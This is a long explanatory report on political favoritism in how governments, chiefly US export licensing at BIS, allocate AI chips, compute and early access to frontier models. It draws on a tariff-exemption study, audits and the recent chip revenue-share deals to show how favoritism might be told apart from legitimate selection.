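# Political favoritism in how states allocate AI chips, compute and frontier models

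## What are states allocating, and what counts as political favoritism?

Political favoritism means giving someone a public benefit because of their political or personal ties rather than because they meet the stated criteria. In AI, the benefit is usually access to something scarce: the chips that AI systems run on, time on publicly funded computers, government contracts, or early use of the strongest models. Governments now control much of this access, partly for security reasons and partly because they want their own AI industries.

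### Chips, compute and models

An AI chip is a processor specialized for AI work. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), which do thousands of simple calculations at once. The American company Nvidia sells the best-known ones, and AMD is its main US rival. Developers need these chips to train a model, which means adjusting billions of internal numbers until its outputs improve, and to run the model each time a customer uses it. Compute is the capacity to do both, and people usually measure it in chips or chip-hours.

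Very few factories can make AI chips. Chen (2026), in *TSMC's AI bottleneck spills demand across the semiconductor supply chain*, reported in July that Nvidia and its competitors still faced shortages because the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had too little capacity to make advanced chips and package them. Memory is also scarce. According to *AI Has a Memory Problem*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, SK Hynix, the leading maker of the fast memory that AI chips depend on, reportedly sold its entire 2026 output in advance. A new memory factory costs $15 billion to $20 billion and usually takes several years to start production, so the shortage could last through at least 2027. Companies with enough cash can reserve future capacity. Uko (2026), in *Nvidia is bankrolling AI accelerator supply chain buildout to reserve production capacity*, described Nvidia's billion-dollar deals with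 six suppliers for capacity that arrives in 2027 and 2028. Even so, Stan (2026), in *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale*, noted that Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, was still describing demand as far above supply in mid-November.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks chip purchases, estimates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. It estimates that Google alone held about a quarter. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, three of the leading model developers, together probably had the equivalent of fewer than 4 million Nvidia H100 chips when manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million, by Epoch AI's count. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of the compute they use from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how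 much computing power is used*.

Frontier models, the most capable ones at a given time, are scarce for a different reason. A finished model is a file that costs almost nothing to copy, but running it takes compute, and the developer or a government may withhold it from people who could misuse it. A model that finds security holes in software is as useful to a thief as to the software's owner, so the order in which people get it matters.

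### Five routes

States allocate these goods in five main ways. The best documented is the export license, a government's permission to ship a controlled item to a given foreign buyer. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues these licenses for AI chips. Companies asked to send 3.4 million chips to China and BIS approved 879,868, about a quarter, according to congressional records described in Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026).

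The newest route is the approval of early model users, since the US government has helped decide which customers get the strongest models first since June 2026. Customers cleared to use a frontier model before its general release are called trusted partners. A bank or software company with this access can use the model to find and fix its own weaknesses before the general release lets others look for them.

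Procurement, the buying of goods and services by government, is much older. Ministries, armies and hospitals buy AI systems as they buy everything else. A large contract brings a supplier revenue, and other customers take it as a sign that the supplier is safe to deal with, just as they take exclusion as a warning.

Public compute programs give researchers or firms free or subsidized time on state-funded computers. They usually serve universities and young companies that cannot afford cloud prices, and applicants normally want more time than the programs can provide.

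Finally, a government may choose a national champion, a firm it singles out for support as its leader in an industry. The support can be money, land, electricity, chips or a promise to buy from the firm, and often several of these together. This route gives the state the most freedom of the five to pick a company by name.

### Rent, discretion and the related terms

Favoritism, patronage, capture and discretion mean different things, though people use the words interchangeably when discussing political influence over such decisions. Patronage is favoritism in which the official gets political or financial support in return for the benefit. An official who helps an old friend and receives nothing commits favoritism but not patronage. Capture is a lasting condition in which an agency serves the firms it oversees, or those with access to it. It can develop without a single improper decision,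 if officials hear from the same few companies for years and come to share their view of the industry. Discretion is an official's freedom to decide a case when no rule dictates the answer. Favoritism works through discretion, but honest officials also use it every day.

The prize in all this is rent, the profit a recipient makes only because others lack the same access. Suppose a chip sells for $30,000 where anyone may buy it, and that this price covers the maker's costs and an ordinary profit. In a country under export controls, where chips are hard to get, buyers will pay $50,000. A license to ship 1,000 chips there is then worth

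1,000 × ($50,000 − $30,000) = $20 million.

That $20 million is rent, because nobody produced anything extra to earn it. If the maker charges the higher price, the maker keeps the rent; if it charges the usual price, the buyer who gets supplied does. A government can also take a share through a levy. A 25% levy on the $50 million of sales would collect $12.5 million and leave $7.5 million of rent. The remaining rent is also roughly the most a company would sensibly spend to influence the decision.

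Real gaps can be much wider than in this example. Ferreira (2026), in *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*, reported asking prices of up to $3.4 million for a server, five to six times the US price, a difference of at least about $2.7 million. This difference overstates what a license would be worth because it is based on the top asking price, part of that price pays smugglers for their risk, and a large legal supply would push the price down. Still, it gives a rough idea of how much money can depend on whether one official signs a license.

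Rental prices for AI chips also change with the rules. On November 16, 2026, BIS announced limits on Chinese companies' remote use of AI chips rented in data centers in other countries. Stan reported that within days sellers were offering thousands of B300 chips, some meant for such data centers, and that rental prices in Asia had dipped.

### Four things that look alike from outside

A well-connected company gets a license. That fact alone fits at least four different stories, and only one of them is favoritism.

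A company that receives an allocation may have earned it by meeting published criteria. In January 2026 BIS set conditions for selling Nvidia's H200 chip to China. According to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026), these include that the Chinese buyer must have compliance procedures for screening its own customers, and that an independent third party in the United States must test the product. An applicant that is approved because it satisfies such conditions receives no favor, even if its chief executive knows many politicians. Members of both parties thought the H200 policy dangerous, and they may have been right, but bad criteria applied evenly are a different problem from favoritism. Neutral criteria will also often select the biggest firms, which tend to have the most contact with officials.

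A government may also pursue a policy aim openly, for example by announcing that it will give priority to firms that build data centers at home. The H200 sales came with terms of this kind. Washington Examiner's *White House approves Nvidia chip sales to China despite bipartisan concerns* lists a cap on China's purchases at 50% of the number sold in the United States and a government share of up to 25% of the revenue. Such terms have little to do with whether a particular buyer is safe, but they are public, so voters can read them and vote against the people who set them.

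An earlier arrangement is a more borderline case of favoritism. In August 2025 President Trump confirmed that Nvidia and AMD would pay the U.S. government 15% of their revenue from China sales in exchange for export licenses. Gordon (2025), in *U.S.-China chip war*, collected reactions to the deal. Jennifer Lind, a political scientist at Dartmouth, said it suggested that "political whim and personalist politics" now determined what the United States banned or permitted. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat on the House China committee, objected that it made security principles "negotiable for the right fee", and the committee's Republican chairman, John Moolenaar, also warned against the precedent. Officials gave policy reasons. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted Chinese developers to stay dependent on American technology, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to keep China's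 Huawei from setting the standard abroad.

The known facts fit a charge of arbitrariness better than one of favoritism. Both companies paid the same rate, the money was to go to the government rather than to a party or a person, and officials defended the deal in public. But the terms came from an agreement with two companies over a weekend, and a third chipmaker had no published rule to apply under. Favoritism would be easy under these conditions, which is a reason to watch for it but doesn't prove that it happened.

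The third explanation is lobbying. Companies know things that officials do not, such as what a chip can do or how long a new factory takes to build. CSIS recounted that in June 2026, American trade associations for telecommunications, cars, medical devices and retail urged the administration to address the memory shortage, because AI data centers were driving up their members' costs. The associations were serving their own interests, but they were also giving the government information it could check and might need. An official who changes course because the information is good has done the job properly. It is a problem if only some companies get a hearing, and it becomes favoritism when the official acts on who is speaking.

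Allocation counts as political favoritism when political ties replace the stated criteria. Suppose two data center companies with the same security record apply for the same chips. One gave money to the president's party and gets its license in two weeks. The other's chief executive criticized the president on television, and its application goes unanswered for eight months, though nobody formally refuses it. Punishing critics is favoritism just as rewarding supporters is, and officials can use delay to do either. An outsider who sees only the two dates cannot know the reason for them, so distinguishing favoritism from legitimate selection requires its own methods.

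Actual decisions mix these explanations. A government can have a sincere aim, hear sound arguments for it from a company that stands to benefit, and then adjust the criteria slightly to favor a donor.

### Why it matters here

The most obvious harm from favoritism is waste. When memory and chip production cannot grow quickly, giving a chip to a politically useful firm means that a better user goes without, perhaps for years. In most markets that user could buy from someone else, but there may be no other seller of AI chips.

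A more specific worry is that favoritism could weaken security screening. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, has given the basic reason for screening buyers, which is that before the United States exports advanced chips, it needs confidence that the Chinese military will not end up with them. Screening fails fairly often even without political interference. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, examined the diversion of chips to unauthorized buyers or uses and concluded that its figures almost certainly understate the problem. One of its examples of opaque ownership is Megaspeed International, a Singapore company that imported $4.6 billion of goods from 2022 to 2025 and whose ultimate owners, C4ADS writes, may have ties to China. This is not evidence of favoritism, but it shows how much depends on officials who are willing to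 ask awkward questions and refuse applicants who answer badly. A junior official will find that harder when the applicant has friends among the official's superiors.

Favoritism can also entrench the companies that are already ahead. The five largest owners of compute increased their share by eight percentage points in under two years, though ordinary purchasing power could explain the whole increase. States might counter this trend, for instance by giving public compute to newcomers. If they favor firms with political connections, they will more likely reinforce it, because established firms have had longer to build those connections.

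The last concern is political power. A government that can grant or withhold chips, contracts and early access to models has leverage over every company that needs them. It may never have to use that leverage, because executives can anticipate retaliation and avoid criticizing the government, which leaves no decision for a court or journalist to examine. The same government could also give its allies tools that its opponents lack. These concerns rest more on incentives than on measured harm, but the incentives grow as models become more useful.

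### Why officials need some discretion anyway

Published rules can remove much of the discretion that allows favoritism in allocating public compute and making routine purchases. They cannot replace discretion in security decisions, because some of the relevant facts are secret and applicants adapt to the rules. A government that suspects a buyer because of an intercepted message usually can't publish the message. A published list of warning signs helps honest sellers, but it also tells a front company which signs to remove.

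Rules are also slow. BIS acted against remote access only after Chinese companies were already renting chips abroad. Official lists can lag too. Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD, all approved buyers, appear on the Defense Department's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies, but the department added some approved recipients only after BIS had cleared their licenses, as Inquisitr noted, citing Bloomberg Law. A rule to refuse every listed company would have let those recipients through, while an official with discretion could have refused them before they were listed.

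An official who can delay chip exports can also speed them up. According to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, three people with knowledge of the matter said that Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees BIS, had pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster. Stanciuc (2026), citing the same reporting in *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official*, adds that he sometimes did so over the objections of other agencies. Officials may hurry for ordinary reasons, such as a backlog or a president's declared policy, so pressure for speed is not by itself evidence that anyone's political ties played a part. But the government may withhold the files that would show the actual reasons on security grounds, which can be genuine.

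## How can favoritism be told apart from legitimate selection?

Outsiders have to infer an official's reasons from dates, paperwork, the treatment of rivals, donation records and occasionally emails. Some of this evidence is much stronger than the rest because it rules out more innocent explanations.

AI chip licensing is too new and too secret for a good statistical study. The closest well-studied case is a US program that let companies apply for exemptions from the first Trump administration's 2018 tariffs on Chinese imports. *The Political Economy of Tariff Exemption Grants* (Fotak, Lee and colleagues, 2024) tests whether political ties affected which companies got them. It also examines exemptions from that year's steel and aluminum tariffs, a program run by BIS, the office that now licenses AI chips.

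### From suspicious dates to a written bargain

Suspicious timing is the weakest evidence of favoritism, because companies tend to lobby when they have an application pending. Lobbying will therefore often come shortly before a decision, even if it has no effect. Meco, a Tennessee maker of grills and furniture, spent $40,000 on lobbying over trade and then won several exemptions. To learn much from that sequence, one would need to know how many similar companies lobbied and lost, and how many won without lobbying.

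Unexplained departures from procedure are somewhat better evidence of favoritism. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General, in *Certain Communications by Department Officials Suggest Improper Influence* (2019), reported that BIS had changed an internal criterion for reviewing steel exemption requests within days of hearing from a company that objected to exemptions. The auditors found no sign that other companies had a chance to comment. They also examined more than 100 meetings and calls between officials and interested parties, none of which had an official record of what was discussed. Favoritism could explain these findings, but so could an overloaded office, since BIS received 105,949 requests in about fifteen months. The company that objected may also have pointed out a real flaw in the criterion.

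Unequal treatment of similar applicants is harder to explain away, if they really are similar. Two requests under the same ten-digit customs code may concern parts of different size or chemical composition, and one company may have documented its case better. Clerical errors also produce unequal treatment. *Decisions on Exclusions from Section 232 Tariffs Were Not Transparent* (2021), a later audit by the Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General, describes a steel request that BIS approved after staff overlooked two objections to it. A journalist comparing that applicant with a refused competitor might well have suspected favoritism.

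A statistical association with political ties is based on hundreds or thousands of decisions, so a single mistake or coincidence has little effect on it. Donors may still differ from other applicants in ways that are relevant to merit, and researchers can adjust only for the differences they can measure. Lobbying is especially ambiguous because it can inform officials and also shows that a company cares enough about the outcome to spend money on it. An average also can't identify which decisions were improper.

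The strongest evidence of favoritism is a document or witness showing an exchange, such as a message in which an official ties an approval to a donation. Contact alone is not enough, because helping local employers is an ordinary part of a legislator's job. Press reports collected by Fotak and colleagues describe members of Congress from both parties intervening for companies that wanted China exemptions. Republican senator Lindsey Graham helped several firms, and Democratic senator Patty Murray lobbied for an exemption for empty coffee pods. Testimony can also be unreliable, since a witness may want leniency and a lobbyist may exaggerate to impress a client.

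Proving patronage normally takes evidence of this last kind. For favoritism without an exchange, good comparisons can make a strong case.

### The tariff-exemption study

The Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) decided on exemptions from the China tariffs by considering whether a tariff would cause severe economic harm, whether the product was available outside China, and whether it was strategically important to China. These criteria left plenty of discretion. Officials treated no single factor as essential and refused 87% of about 53,000 requests, according to *U.S.-China Trade* (2021), an audit by GAO, the congressional watchdog. The exemptions they granted covered $53 billion of imports and cost the government $12.6 billion a year in tariff revenue, according to the Paris School of Economics' *Exclusions for Sale?* (2024).

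Fotak and colleagues collected 52,747 applications and kept the 7,015 that came from publicly traded companies with complete data. USTR had approved 1,022 of these, or 14.6%. The researchers measured political ties in three ways:

- donations to each party's politicians from the company's political action committee (PAC), a fund that the company sponsors and that its employees and other associates pay into;
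- the company's spending on lobbying;
- whether it had hired a lobbyist who worked in the Trump administration, before or afterwards.

The tariff study measured donations and lobbying from the 2016 election cycle and divided both by the company's assets, so that a company would not look politically active merely because it was large. The early date matters because companies were unlikely to have donated in 2016 to escape tariffs that did not yet exist. Share prices of affected companies generally fell around the tariff announcements, which suggests that investors had not fully expected the tariffs.

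In a summary for a general audience, Fotak and colleagues reported that successful applicants had given Republicans a simple average of $3.80 per $1 million of assets, compared with $1.70 for unsuccessful applicants. Successful applicants had given less to Democrats than unsuccessful ones had, $0.31 compared with $0.57.

Differences between industries or products might explain those gaps, so the researchers used a probit model, a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes. It gives each application a score and converts the score into a probability:

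probability of approval = Φ(b₀ + b₁R + b₂D + b₃L + controls).

R and D are donations to Republicans and Democrats, L is lobbying, and Φ is a function based on the bell curve that turns any score into a number between 0 and 1. The controls include the company's size, profitability, investment and industry, the type of product, and the round of tariffs. A computer finds the b values that best fit the actual decisions. If b₁ is positive, the larger Republican donor of two companies that match on everything else in the model had the better chance.

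An increase of one standard deviation (a measure of how widely companies differ) in Republican donations was associated with a 3.94 percentage point increase in the probability of approval. The same increase in Democratic donations was associated with a 3.40-point decrease, and in lobbying with a 2.15-point increase. Companies that had hired lobbyists linked to the administration also did better. The researchers estimate that political spending added a net 94 approvals. The official criteria also mattered, since products with substitutes outside China were 3.3 points less likely to get an exemption.

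These estimates describe how a company's chance of approval changed with the amount it gave. Public Citizen, an advocacy group, wrote that a company's chances rose to 1 in 5 if it had donated to Republicans and fell to 1 in 10 if it had donated to Democrats. Those odds seem to come from adding 3.94 to 14.6 and subtracting 3.40 from 14.6, which gives about 18.5% and 11.2%, but nobody observed those approval rates among donors. The published averages imply that USTR approved about 15% of applications from companies with a PAC and 14% from companies without one, so simply being a donor made little difference. The party and the amount relative to the company's size did matter.

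### How much weight the result can bear

The penalty for Democratic donations is the most telling finding. If donations only got a company a hearing, and the hearing only helped officials understand the company's problem, giving to Democrats should at worst have had no effect.

The donation results also held when Fotak and colleagues removed strongly Republican states, compared companies within the same state, dropped the industries that gave most to Republicans, and adjusted for employment and exposure to political risk. Another check used only the 1,836 applications in which different companies had applied under the same product code and received different answers. In that sample, Democratic donations still clearly lowered the odds of approval, but the Republican advantage was only weakly significant. The lobbying result was less robust and lost significance when the researchers compared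 companies within states.

A company's location may still explain part of the pattern. Lopatin, Mendoza and Westenberg (2024), in *Section 301 and politics*, found that approval became more likely as a county's Republican vote share rose. Officials may have been favoring Republican areas rather than Republican donors, and comparing companies within a state doesn't settle this, because counties within a state vote very differently. Rewarding areas for their votes would also be political favoritism, but a different kind from rewarding donors.

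The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. A simpler linear version of the model gives effects of about 8 points for Republican donations and 6 for Democratic ones, roughly double the headline figures. The significance tests also rely partly on grouping applications by tariff round, and having only four rounds can make the results look more certain than they are.

A more basic problem is that the paper contradicts itself about one of its control variables. It reports that products on a list of China's strategic industries were 67 percentage points less likely to win an exemption, and that USTR "virtually never" approved them. Yet its table of averages shows 62% of the approved applications on that list. That would be more than 600 approvals, and a higher approval rate than for unlisted products (about 23% against 9%). However, the donation estimates barely change when the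 researchers leave this variable out.

Fotak and colleagues interpret their findings as a quid pro quo, but the evidence for that is weaker. For a typical company in the sample, with $7.3 billion in assets, one standard deviation of Republican donations is only about $44,000, while an approval added about $51 million to the median company's market value. That would be a remarkably low price. The companies had also donated before there was an exemption to buy, and the researchers found no advantage for those that had contributed to Trump's inauguration. The donations may have worked less as payments than as a sign of which side a company was on, which would be favoritism but not necessarily patronage.

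USTR's exemptions were also poorly suited to rewarding particular companies. Each one applied to a product, so any importer of that product could use it, including a competitor that had donated to Democrats. An export license for chips names the parties to a sale, which makes it easier to favor or punish a particular company.

The study covers only one administration. The researchers said they did not yet know whether the Biden administration would have behaved differently, because it had opened new applications only in October 2024 and had decided very few of them.

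### The steel and aluminum contrast

For the metal tariffs, Fotak and colleagues ran a similar model on 14,671 applications and found no statistically significant link between approval and either donations or lobbying. Objections from other companies and the lack of a US-made substitute did predict the outcome. The researchers had expected this because the Commerce Department published the applications, invited comments and worked under an inspector general. Lehigh University, where one of them teaches, also mentioned congressional oversight in its account of the study.

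The contrast is weaker than it sounds. The table shows the two programs' approval rates and the model's coefficients for donations, with 95% confidence intervals calculated from the published results.

| | China tariffs (USTR) | Steel and aluminum tariffs (Commerce) |
|---|---|---|
| Share approved | 14.6% | 88.8% |
| Republican donations | 0.058 (0.020 to 0.095) | 0.064 (−0.59 to 0.72) |
| Democratic donations | −0.181 (−0.25 to −0.11) | −0.257 (−0.67 to 0.16) |

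The steel coefficients have the same signs as the China ones and are, if anything, slightly larger. They are not significant because the metal applicants differed little in how much they gave, which makes the intervals wide. Coefficients from two different models are not strictly comparable, but the steel analysis could easily have missed an effect as strong per dollar as the one in the China program. The steel data do make it unlikely that ordinary differences in donations mattered as much among these applicants as among those seeking China exemptions.

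The inspector general opened an audit in October 2018, seven months after the program began, and published the warning about improper influence a year later, when BIS had already decided more than 50,000 requests. The possibility of an audit may have discouraged political favoritism, but the auditors found problems with the process. In 67 of the 115 cases they tested, Commerce staff had not documented why they thought American producers could supply the product. BIS had also changed the stated reasons for several refusals after posting them, without telling the public.

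Another possible explanation is that exemptions were not scarce. Commerce approved almost nine in ten of the requests in the sample, so most applicants did not need political connections. Christine McDaniel of the Mercatus Center, a research institute, told the Washington Examiner that the government was under more pressure to grant exemptions because the metal tariffs hit American manufacturers' imports from many countries, not just China. She also said the process itself was easier.

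Political influence may also have helped the US metal producers that objected to exemption requests. An objection sharply reduced a request's chances. In 66 of the cases that the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General tested, the objector claimed to have relevant confidential information but gave no public summary of it, and BIS refused all 66 requests. An objector also prompted the change in BIS's review criterion. Fotak and colleagues measured the political ties of the companies asking for exemptions, not of those objecting, and they counted objections as part of the official criteria. Any favoritism toward well-connected steelmakers would therefore have appeared in their results as proper use of those criteria.

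Oversight may have helped, but the two programs differed in too many other ways for a comparison to show it. A better test would follow one program before and after it gained an independent auditor.

### How many decisions would a test need?

Suppose an agency approves 18.5% of applications from one party's donors and 11.2% from the other's. These are the figures constructed above from the tariff study, used here only as an example. A researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting the gap (80% power) while accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm when no gap exists. The number of decisions needed in each group is approximately

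n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.185 × 0.815 + 0.112 × 0.888) ÷ (0.185 − 0.112)² ≈ 370.

The 1.96 comes from the 5% limit on false alarms and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Because the formula divides by the square of the gap, halving the gap would roughly quadruple the number.

It also assumes that each decision is independent. In the tariff study the average company filed about 19 applications, and the same officials tend to reach similar answers when they judge the same company repeatedly. A standard correction multiplies n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of applications per company and ρ measures how alike their outcomes are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Even a ρ of 0.1 raises the requirement from 370 decisions per group to about 1,050. If every company got the same answer on all its applications, the researcher would need 370 companies per group.

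This simple comparison would have been difficult even with the tariff data. Donors filed about 2,100 of the 7,015 applications, but companies that had given to just one party filed only about 500. That is one reason to study the amounts given instead of sorting companies into two groups.

Favoritism is much harder to detect in chip licensing. The congressional license records released in November 2026 cover hundreds of thousands of chips, but a license for 50,000 chips is still one decision. Most of the chips come from Nvidia and AMD, so comparing exporters by their donations largely means comparing two firms. The decisions are also not independent, since one change in the president's China policy can open or close the market for every applicant at once. With 20 independent decisions in each group, a researcher could reliably detect only a huge gap, such as approval rates of 70% and 30%.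 Finding no significant gap in a sample that small would not rule out favoritism.

When there are only a few cases, researchers can learn more by comparing how applications were handled as well as whether they were approved. They can compare how long similar applications waited, what conditions BIS attached, and whether officials overruled the same objections for one applicant but not for another. To do this, they need the refused, withdrawn and unanswered applications as well as the approvals. USTR published the requests for tariff exemptions along with its decisions, which allowed Fotak and colleagues to compare successful applicants with unsuccessful ones.

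## How does a US chip export license work, and where does discretion enter?

Waiting times, license conditions and overruled objections can all reveal favoritism, and each comes from a particular step in the licensing process. For example, Nvidia might apply for a license to sell 10,000 H200 chips to a Chinese cloud company.

### One application, step by step

Nvidia applies to BIS electronically, naming the chip, quantity, buyer and intended use. Under *Part 750* of its export regulations, BIS has nine days to check the paperwork and send a case like this to the Departments of Defense, State and Energy. Defense mainly considers military uses, Energy nuclear uses, and State foreign policy.

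Each department has 30 days to recommend approval, approval with conditions, or refusal. A department that recommends refusal must give reasons and cite the statute and regulation that support them. If a department misses the deadline, BIS treats it as having no objection, so an understaffed department can lose its chance to object.

When the departments disagree, the case goes to the Operating Committee, whose chair decides alone. A department that still objects can appeal up to three times, and the last appeal goes to the president.

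| Stage | Time limit | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| BIS's first check | 9 days | Career staff, under a political appointee |
| Review by Defense, State and Energy | 30 days | Career staff, under political appointees |
| Operating Committee | 14 days | The chair, a career Commerce official |
| Advisory Committee on Export Policy | 5 days to appeal, 11 to decide | The departments by majority vote, with a politically appointed assistant secretary of commerce in the chair |
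| Export Administration Review Board | 5 days to appeal, 11 to decide | The departments by majority vote, with the commerce secretary in the chair |
| President | 5 days to appeal | The president |

These limits add up to 90 days, the official maximum for resolving an application or referring it to the president. A case can lawfully take much longer because the 90 days exclude time the applicant spends answering questions or negotiating conditions, and usually time US officials spend checking the buyer. Part 750 does not provide for automatic approval if BIS misses a deadline.

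Few applications reach the upper levels of this process. Mi-Yong Kim, who chaired the Operating Committee from 2015 to 2021, wrote in *Behind The Curtain At Commerce's Operating Committee* (Bass, Berry & Sims) that about 1% of applications traditionally reached the committee. Departments appealed 5% to 10% of its decisions, or 5 to 10 of every 10,000 applications. Kim was defending the process against a proposed change, and her figures predate the main controls on AI chips. She also described a surge of disputes after new restrictions on the Chinese company Huawei left it unclear what officials should approve, so vague policy can move decisions from career staff toward political appointees.

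If BIS approves the sale, the license names the parties and the use, limits the quantity and value, and normally lasts four years. BIS can add conditions, such as reporting requirements, and can revoke any license without notice. After shipment, US officials may visit the buyer to check that the chips are where they should be, though in China they need the government's cooperation. If BIS plans to refuse, it must explain why as far as security allows, and the company has 20 days to respond. If it does refuse, the company can appeal to the under secretary who runs BIS, another political appointee.

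### Easier ways to change the result

Political appointees can intervene in an application without waiting for a dispute to reach them. They can press staff to hurry one application and leave another in the queue. Jeffrey Kessler, the current under secretary, reportedly pushed for speed on H200 sales. The commerce secretary can also call a meeting of the Review Board about an application even if no department has appealed.

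Their greatest influence is over the policy that staff apply. Until January 2026, an application to sell H200s to China faced a presumption of denial, so staff would normally refuse it. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced this with case-by-case review for chips below two performance limits. Exporters must certify, among other things, that the sales will not delay any American customer's order. BIS made the change without inviting public comment, which the law allows.

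An application that meets the conditions moves from presumed denial to a review that BIS calls "discretionary", so the company can still be denied a license. BIS expected about 100 more applications a year because of the change, far fewer than the thousands of decisions in the tariff-exemption study.

A backlog makes this discretion more valuable, because an official's attention is then worth money even to an applicant who would eventually succeed. Reuters reported in August 2025 that thousands of applications were stuck and that one official called the backlog the longest in more than 30 years. In fiscal 2023, BIS had handled nearly 38,000 applications, taking an average of 38 days for each. The problem persisted in April 2026, when Bloomberg Law's *Trump's AI Chip Export Push Stymied by Bureaucratic Bottleneck* (2026) described licensing bottlenecks, staff departures and a lack of policy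 direction at BIS.

### Secrecy, courts and fees

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main law behind chip licensing, makes favoritism hard to expose. It lets the government withhold license applications and related information from the public unless the commerce secretary finds that disclosure would serve the national interest. The government has a good reason to keep applications confidential, since they reveal prices, customers and technical details that competitors would like to see.

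Congress can see more because the chair or the senior minority member of a relevant committee can request the files, but only the full committee can decide to publish them. A president's party can therefore usually block publication while it controls the committee. A later amendment, reproduced by CustomsMobile, also requires a report to Congress that gives the applicant's name and a description of the item for each covered application.

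Even applicants learn little about their own cases. The Act calls for transparency about the reasons for refusals, but Kim wrote that companies were told the decision and not the details of each department's objections. So the written objections that would help a researcher compare two applicants remain in government files.

A company that suspects favoritism can't easily get those files through a lawsuit either. In the U.S. Code, *Administrative procedure* (2024) exempts decisions under the Act from the federal laws that normally let courts overturn arbitrary agency decisions. The company can still argue that officials violated the Constitution or exceeded their legal powers, but those claims are harder to win than a claim that BIS treated similar applicants differently for no good reason.

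The Act also prohibits the government from charging a fee in connection with "the submission, processing, or consideration of any application" for a license.

### The 15% and 25% revenue shares

The fee ban became a serious issue with the 15% licensing deal of August 2025, which covered Nvidia's H20 and AMD's MI308 chips. Nobody had settled how the government would collect the money, and Fortune (2025) reported that the Commerce Department was still working out the legal details. In late August, Nvidia told investors that the government had published no regulation requiring the payment and that the company had not yet shipped any H20s under the new licenses. In September, House members wrote to ask for the arrangement's legal and constitutional basis (Office of Rep. Linda Sánchez, 2025).

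The constitutional objection rests on the Export Clause: "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." In *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998), the Supreme Court struck down a harbor charge on exports because it depended on the value of the cargo and not on the exporter's use of the port. A charge set as a percentage of revenue is open to the same objection because it also depends on the value of the goods. The government could reply that the companies agreed to pay, which would make the arrangement a contract and not a tax, but the companies could not sell the chips without agreeing.

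The government can also argue in its defense that TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan. The Cato Institute noted that the constitutional claim is weaker for chips that are not shipped from a US state, but it still considered the payments unlawful because the ban on license fees applies wherever the shipment starts.

The government used a different method for the H200. President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the chip to China in exchange for a 25% share, and in January 2026 he imposed a 25% import tariff. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips*, the chips travel from Taiwan to the United States for a security review, the importer pays the tariff, and the chips then go on to China.

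Importers can often reclaim the duty on goods they re-export, a refund known as drawback, but this tariff does not allow it (EY, 2026). Nvidia cannot easily avoid the tariff by shipping directly from Taiwan, because BIS moved only exports from the United States to case-by-case review, and direct shipments still face a presumption of denial. The tariff and the license rule cover much the same chips, but Cassidy Levy Kent's *Initial Section 232 Actions on Semiconductors, Critical Minerals Announced* observed that the tariff proclamation makes no explicit connection to the rule.

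Calling the payment an import tariff helps the government under both the Export Clause and the fee ban. But White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* explains that the tariff applies to chips not intended for use in the United States, so critics can call it in effect an export tax. Routing the chips through the United States also weakens the geographical defense, since they now leave from a US state. A Lawfare article argues that the payments are illegal under the Export Control Reform Act and that companies and states can sue. The chipmakers have little reason to sue, because they would rather pay than lose the sales, and they will need BIS's approval again.

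The 25% version leaves less room for favoritism than the 15% deal did. The rate and the chip specifications are public, so a third chipmaker can see how to qualify without negotiating its own agreement, though BIS still decides on each license. Charging for access also damages trust in the controls. American Action Forum's *Trump's Political Tax on Nvidia Chips to China* argued that the 15% deal meant either the security risk had been overstated or the administration was willing to ignore it for leverage.

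### Fixed tiers instead of individual decisions

The Biden administration had tried to settle more of these questions in advance. Its AI Diffusion Rule, published a week before Biden left office in January 2025, sorted countries into three tiers. The United States and 18 close partners could buy AI chips freely. About 150 other countries were capped, by default at the equivalent of roughly 50,000 H100 chips each through 2027, but data center operators that passed a security review could import more. Countries under a US arms embargo, including China and Russia, remained largely barred from buying the chips.

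Critics found the middle tier arbitrary. It included Israel, Mexico, Switzerland and Poland (Goldman 2025, *Nvidia lashes out at Biden's last-minute export controls on AI chips*). Germany was in the top tier, so the rule treated members of the European Union's single market differently. Nvidia's head of government affairs, Ned Finkle, called the rule "sweeping overreach" and complained that the government had drafted it in secret. American Action Forum objected that fixed tiers adapt too slowly to changes in AI. The administration covered so many countries to stop China from getting chips through third countries.

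Tiers limit favoritism toward individual companies. If every company in Poland faces the same cap, a Polish firm gains less from knowing an American official. But officials still have to decide which tier Poland belongs in, and governments could negotiate higher caps, so some of the opportunity for favoritism moves from companies to countries. Goldman anticipated that Trump might use chip licenses to bargain with middle-tier governments.

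The tiers were never put into practice. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Commerce Department announced in a press release that it would not enforce the rule, though the rule remained in the regulations. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) concluded that the press release was itself a rule and that the department should have submitted it to Congress before it took effect.

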